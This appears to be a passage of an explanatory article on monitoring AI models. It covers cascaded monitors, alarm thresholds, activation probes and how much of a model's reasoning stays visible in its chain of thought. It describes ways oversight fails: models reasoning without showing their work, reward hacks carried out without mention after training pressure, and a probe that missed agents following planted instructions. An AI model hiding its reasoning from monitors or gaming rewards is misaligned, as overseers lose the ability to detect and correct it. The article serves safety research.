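One remedy is to use a monitor that needs little compute to choose which cases a more careful one examines. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic, in which activation probes are followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Suppose a second monitor examined the 12,076 alarms in the example, caught 90% of the harmful requests among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. That would leave about 79 correct alarms and 120 false ones, so 40% of the remaining alarms would be correct.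 This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same alarming words cause false alarms in both, the second will remove fewer of the first one's errors.

Later stages cannot recover the 12 harmful requests that the first monitor missed. The first stage should therefore have a lenient threshold for flagging requests. An operator who judges this stage only by its false alarms may set the threshold too strictly.

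### From a score to an alarm

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured how many cases monitors catch at thresholds chosen in advance to keep false alarms within a fixed budget. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with text, had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of cases with a 5% false-alarm budget and 74% with a 10% budget. A similar monitor that predicted refusals before the response had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught more of its cases at the same budgets, 72% and 78%.

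The gap was much larger for an agent that read planted instructions. A probe applied just after a Qwen2.5-7B agent read the planted text predicted, with an AUROC of 0.92, whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. But at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out that goal at least once. For the two main monitors, the thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of about 19% to 20%.

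Part of the problem is what counts as one case. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as a single case, so a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the budget. This is stricter than judging each attempt separately, but any monitor that checks an agent repeatedly faces the same difficulty. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

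$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a false-alarm rate of $p = 0.05$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless run is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Checks on the same run tend to give similar results, so the real figure would usually be lower. But an operator who sets the threshold using single steps may still be surprised by how many long, harmless tasks trigger an alarm.

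The operator also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ that at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless cases will trigger an alarm, the number $m$ of independent harmless cases must satisfy

$$m \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. One of Gao's tests, with agents operating websites, had only 23 cases, so he set no threshold, even though the AUROC was 0.87. The stricter threshold in the table above, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, would require 2,995 cases.

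A large company can easily collect 3,000 ordinary requests. It is harder to make sure they resemble next month's traffic, and harder still to find enough real harmful cases to measure how many the monitor catches. The formula does not measure this catch rate, and a threshold can keep false alarms within the allowed limit by almost never raising an alarm.

None of the four settings met Gao's full standard for a valid alarm. In two of them, though, activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates, and Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. He points out that a model's activations are computed from its input, so they can't contain information absent from that input. An ideal reader of the same input could do at least as well. A probe's advantage is that it uses the model's processing, with little extra computation, to extract information a weaker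 reader would miss.

### How much of the reasoning is still visible

Reading the chain of thought fails when the model's decision doesn't depend on it. The text may also reveal the decision late, as Boppana and colleagues found with recall questions. Or it may give no sign of the decision halfway through, as when an agent in Jia and colleagues' work changed a user's password.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitors can learn from a model's reasoning. One is that models struggle to leave information out of it, even when told to. The other is that models have more need to write out intermediate results when a task has many dependent steps. A plan to break into a company's network is therefore more likely to appear in the text than a decision to answer a simple harmful question. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought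 are typically easier to monitor, which fits this account.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested the second reason on 13 models. It combined ordinary benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The frontier models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing, but continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring them made only a small difference.

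This is encouraging for monitoring, but the test covers a narrow skill. A model that can't avoid a keyword might still leave out its reason for an action, particularly if it never needed to write that reason down. *Monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can detect what a model is doing, requires the relevant information to appear in the text.

Models are getting better at reasoning without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that this ability improves with some architecture changes and as models get better at predicting text in their initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also increase models' control over their chain of thought. In the March study, however, one small model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect probably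 depends on the kind of training. OpenAI's researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with better reasoning without text, and urges all frontier developers to publish such evidence for their own models.

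Given these findings, the results of the early-commitment experiments may not hold for stronger models. Answers to ordering puzzles were hard to predict in advance because small models had to work through the puzzles in writing. If a stronger model can do the same work within its layers, it may settle on an answer before writing the first word. Boppana and colleagues already found this for recall questions in their large models, but not in their smallest.

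The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about whether this had already happened. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model appeared to do less of its thinking in visible text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by around forty researchers. It described monitoring a model's visible reasoning as promising but fragile, and asked developers to test for monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether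 to train or release a model.

OpenAI's own tests support part of the concern. The Stack reports that in these tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models and was more often empty or nearly empty.

The cause of the drop in Astra's monitorability is less certain. Tech Brew describes reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which the network feeds its internal results back through itself instead of writing out every step. Such a model would have much less need than a standard transformer to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. But OpenAI says it is confident that architecture changes did not cause the drop, which it links to the model's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's November study still suggests that architecture could reduce monitorability in other models.

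Training can also make the text less informative without making the model better at silent reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a small experiment from the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which training applied pressure directly to the visible reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

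Training may also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and in other models it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. Developers could therefore keep written reasoning useful for longer, though the method has not yet been shown to work on a model that no longer needs that reasoning to solve its tasks.

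### Activation monitors in production

If models write out less of their reasoning, operators will depend more on activations to monitor them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards methods that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

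Investigators would also need such methods after an incident. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and Henry notes that they had no access to the main model involved. He found no mention of activations in their report or OpenAI's. The transcripts could show what the agents had written about their plans, but nobody could check those accounts against what the model had computed.

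Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false details in such descriptions, which is one reason for caution. Waiting for a theme to recur across several tokens should reduce false alarms, but it also leaves less time to act on an early signal.
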